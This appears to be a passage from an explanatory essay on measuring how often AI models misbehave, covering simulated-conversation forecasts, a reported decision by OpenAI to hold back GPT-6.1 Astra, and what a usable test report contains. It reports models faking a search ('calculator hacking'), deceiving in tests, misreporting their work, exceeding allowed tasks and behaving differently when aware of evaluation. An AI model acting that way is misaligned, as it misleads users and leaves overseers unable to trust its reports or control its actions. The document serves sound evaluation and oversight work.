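The simulation did better where conduct had changed, beating the simple forecast on eight of the 11 kinds of misconduct whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. The simulation also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before. In 13 cases with large changes, the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misconduct would become more or less common 12 times,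 and the usual tests only seven times. So a set of unusually hard prompts may be a poor guide even to which of two models will behave better in ordinary use.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been that the simulation ran the model somewhat differently from ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since addressed. They estimate that without such differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

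Realistic tests are harder to build when the model uses tools. A model that edits files and sends requests over the internet could do real damage during a test, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated piece of work and asked which was real. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. Once the imitator could consult the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. However, the judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a different judge might notice differences that both miss.

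Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in about 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An independent tester could therefore learn something from public data, but not enough to settle a close decision.

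A simulation of one million realistic conversations will probably miss very rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the simulation has less than a 10 percent chance of including it. Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance. To find such failures, they have to go back to searching for them deliberately, which won't show how common the failures are.

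### Standards and rates

Somebody has to decide what counts as a failure before testers can count failures. Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should act, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Prama and colleagues asked two readers to list the traits that developers' documents describe. The readers noted "chain of command" and "humanity should be in control" from OpenAI's, and "broadly ethical" and "avoid false impressions" from Anthropic's.

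These phrases are standards, like a shop's rule that clerks must return excess change, and are not evidence that a model meets them. Prama and colleagues mix the two by including a test result from Meta's documents, "honesty rate of 89.1%", in their list. They also treat how often a document mentions a trait as a sign of the trait's importance, but a developer might state its strictest rule only once.

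The same conduct can produce very different failure rates, depending on what a tester counts as a failure. Suppose the chain instructs Max to tell customers that refunds take ten days, when they take two, and Max does so every time. The tester will record no failures if only disobedience counts, but a failure in every conversation if creating a false impression counts.

Taubenfeld and colleagues used people's opinions as their standard instead. When people largely agreed about the best action in an everyday dilemma, some of the leading models recommended the opposite in 15 to 20 percent of cases. This figure measures how often the models' advice contradicted the majority view, which may have been wrong.

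### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In early September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and described it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of what a user has allowed. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings can be right because the tests used different situations, so a buyer who asked only which model "respects its limits" would get two opposite answers.

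OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work.

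Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. A model that gives up at the first difficulty will rarely exceed its authority, so a developer who measured only violations could choose a useless model.

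To make such a decision, a developer needs to predict how often the model will exceed its authority and decide how much harm to tolerate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model does so in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and the new one in 5 of every 10,000. If users give the model 10 million tasks a month, the new model would commit 5,000 violations a month instead of 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the violations are, since reading an unnecessary file is much less serious than deleting a customer's records. It also depends on how many of them users can catch and reverse, and on how much the extra persistence is worth.

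If the developer would tolerate 2,000 such violations a month, it should hold the model back or limit its use to 4 million tasks. The model would have the same dispositions in either case. The developer does not have to decide whether the model is good or bad overall, and a verdict of "fairly good" would not help it choose between the two plans. No test can determine how many violations to tolerate, because that is a moral and practical judgement.

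The press reports give neither GPT-6.1 Astra's failure rate nor the rate OpenAI would have accepted. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to passing or whether OpenAI held its next model to the same standard.

That model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November along with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Faulty reporting of its work was one of the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have found the new fault rarer or less harmful, which would justify a different decision, but readers would need the rates and the threshold to check. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean alignment has worsened, because tests become more misleading as models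 improve. This is plausible given the increase in evaluation awareness, though nobody has measured the size of the effect.

OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after a separate incident. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Cutting off access removes the opportunity without changing the disposition, like the company card for Nora's taxi fares, so a test without internet access would not show what the models would do with it.

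### What a usable report contains

A test report is useful to the chain only if the chain can use it to predict what Max will do for customers. The report needs five entries, filled in here with invented results.

| Part | Entry for Max |
|---|---|
| Conduct tested | Giving a customer's address to anyone else |
| Conditions | The current model and instructions, with access to the customer database; one new reply in each of 3,000 conversations drawn at random from last month |
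| Rate with uncertainty | 3 failures in 3,000, or 0.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.29 percent) |
| Situations left out | Conversations with attachments or in languages other than English; customers who keep pressing over several replies |
| When to test again | After any change to the model, instructions or tools, and in any case after three months |

With this report, the chain can expect about 1,000 leaked addresses in a million conversations, though any number between 200 and 2,900 would be unsurprising. It can then decide whether to use Max or to take away Max's access to addresses.

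Developers already publish some of this. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has separate sections on respecting warnings, deceiving users about code and handling a broken search tool. These are more useful than a single score for "alignment". Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training the model. That detail belongs under "conditions", because a model may do better on tests that resemble its training.

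The fourth entry is the easiest to neglect because testers have no results to put in it. Williams and colleagues state fairly clearly that their ChatGPT forecasts excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A company that wants a model to process attached invoices should therefore not rely on those forecasts.

Conduct can change between tests, so a fixed date for the next test is not enough. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of a typical kind of misconduct varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes in what users asked for, and some from OpenAI's edits to the model's instructions. The chain could catch such changes by checking a random sample of Max's real conversations every week, using the same definition of failure as in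 the test. If the weekly rate rose well above 0.29 percent, the chain would know the report was out of date, even if nobody had told it of any change.
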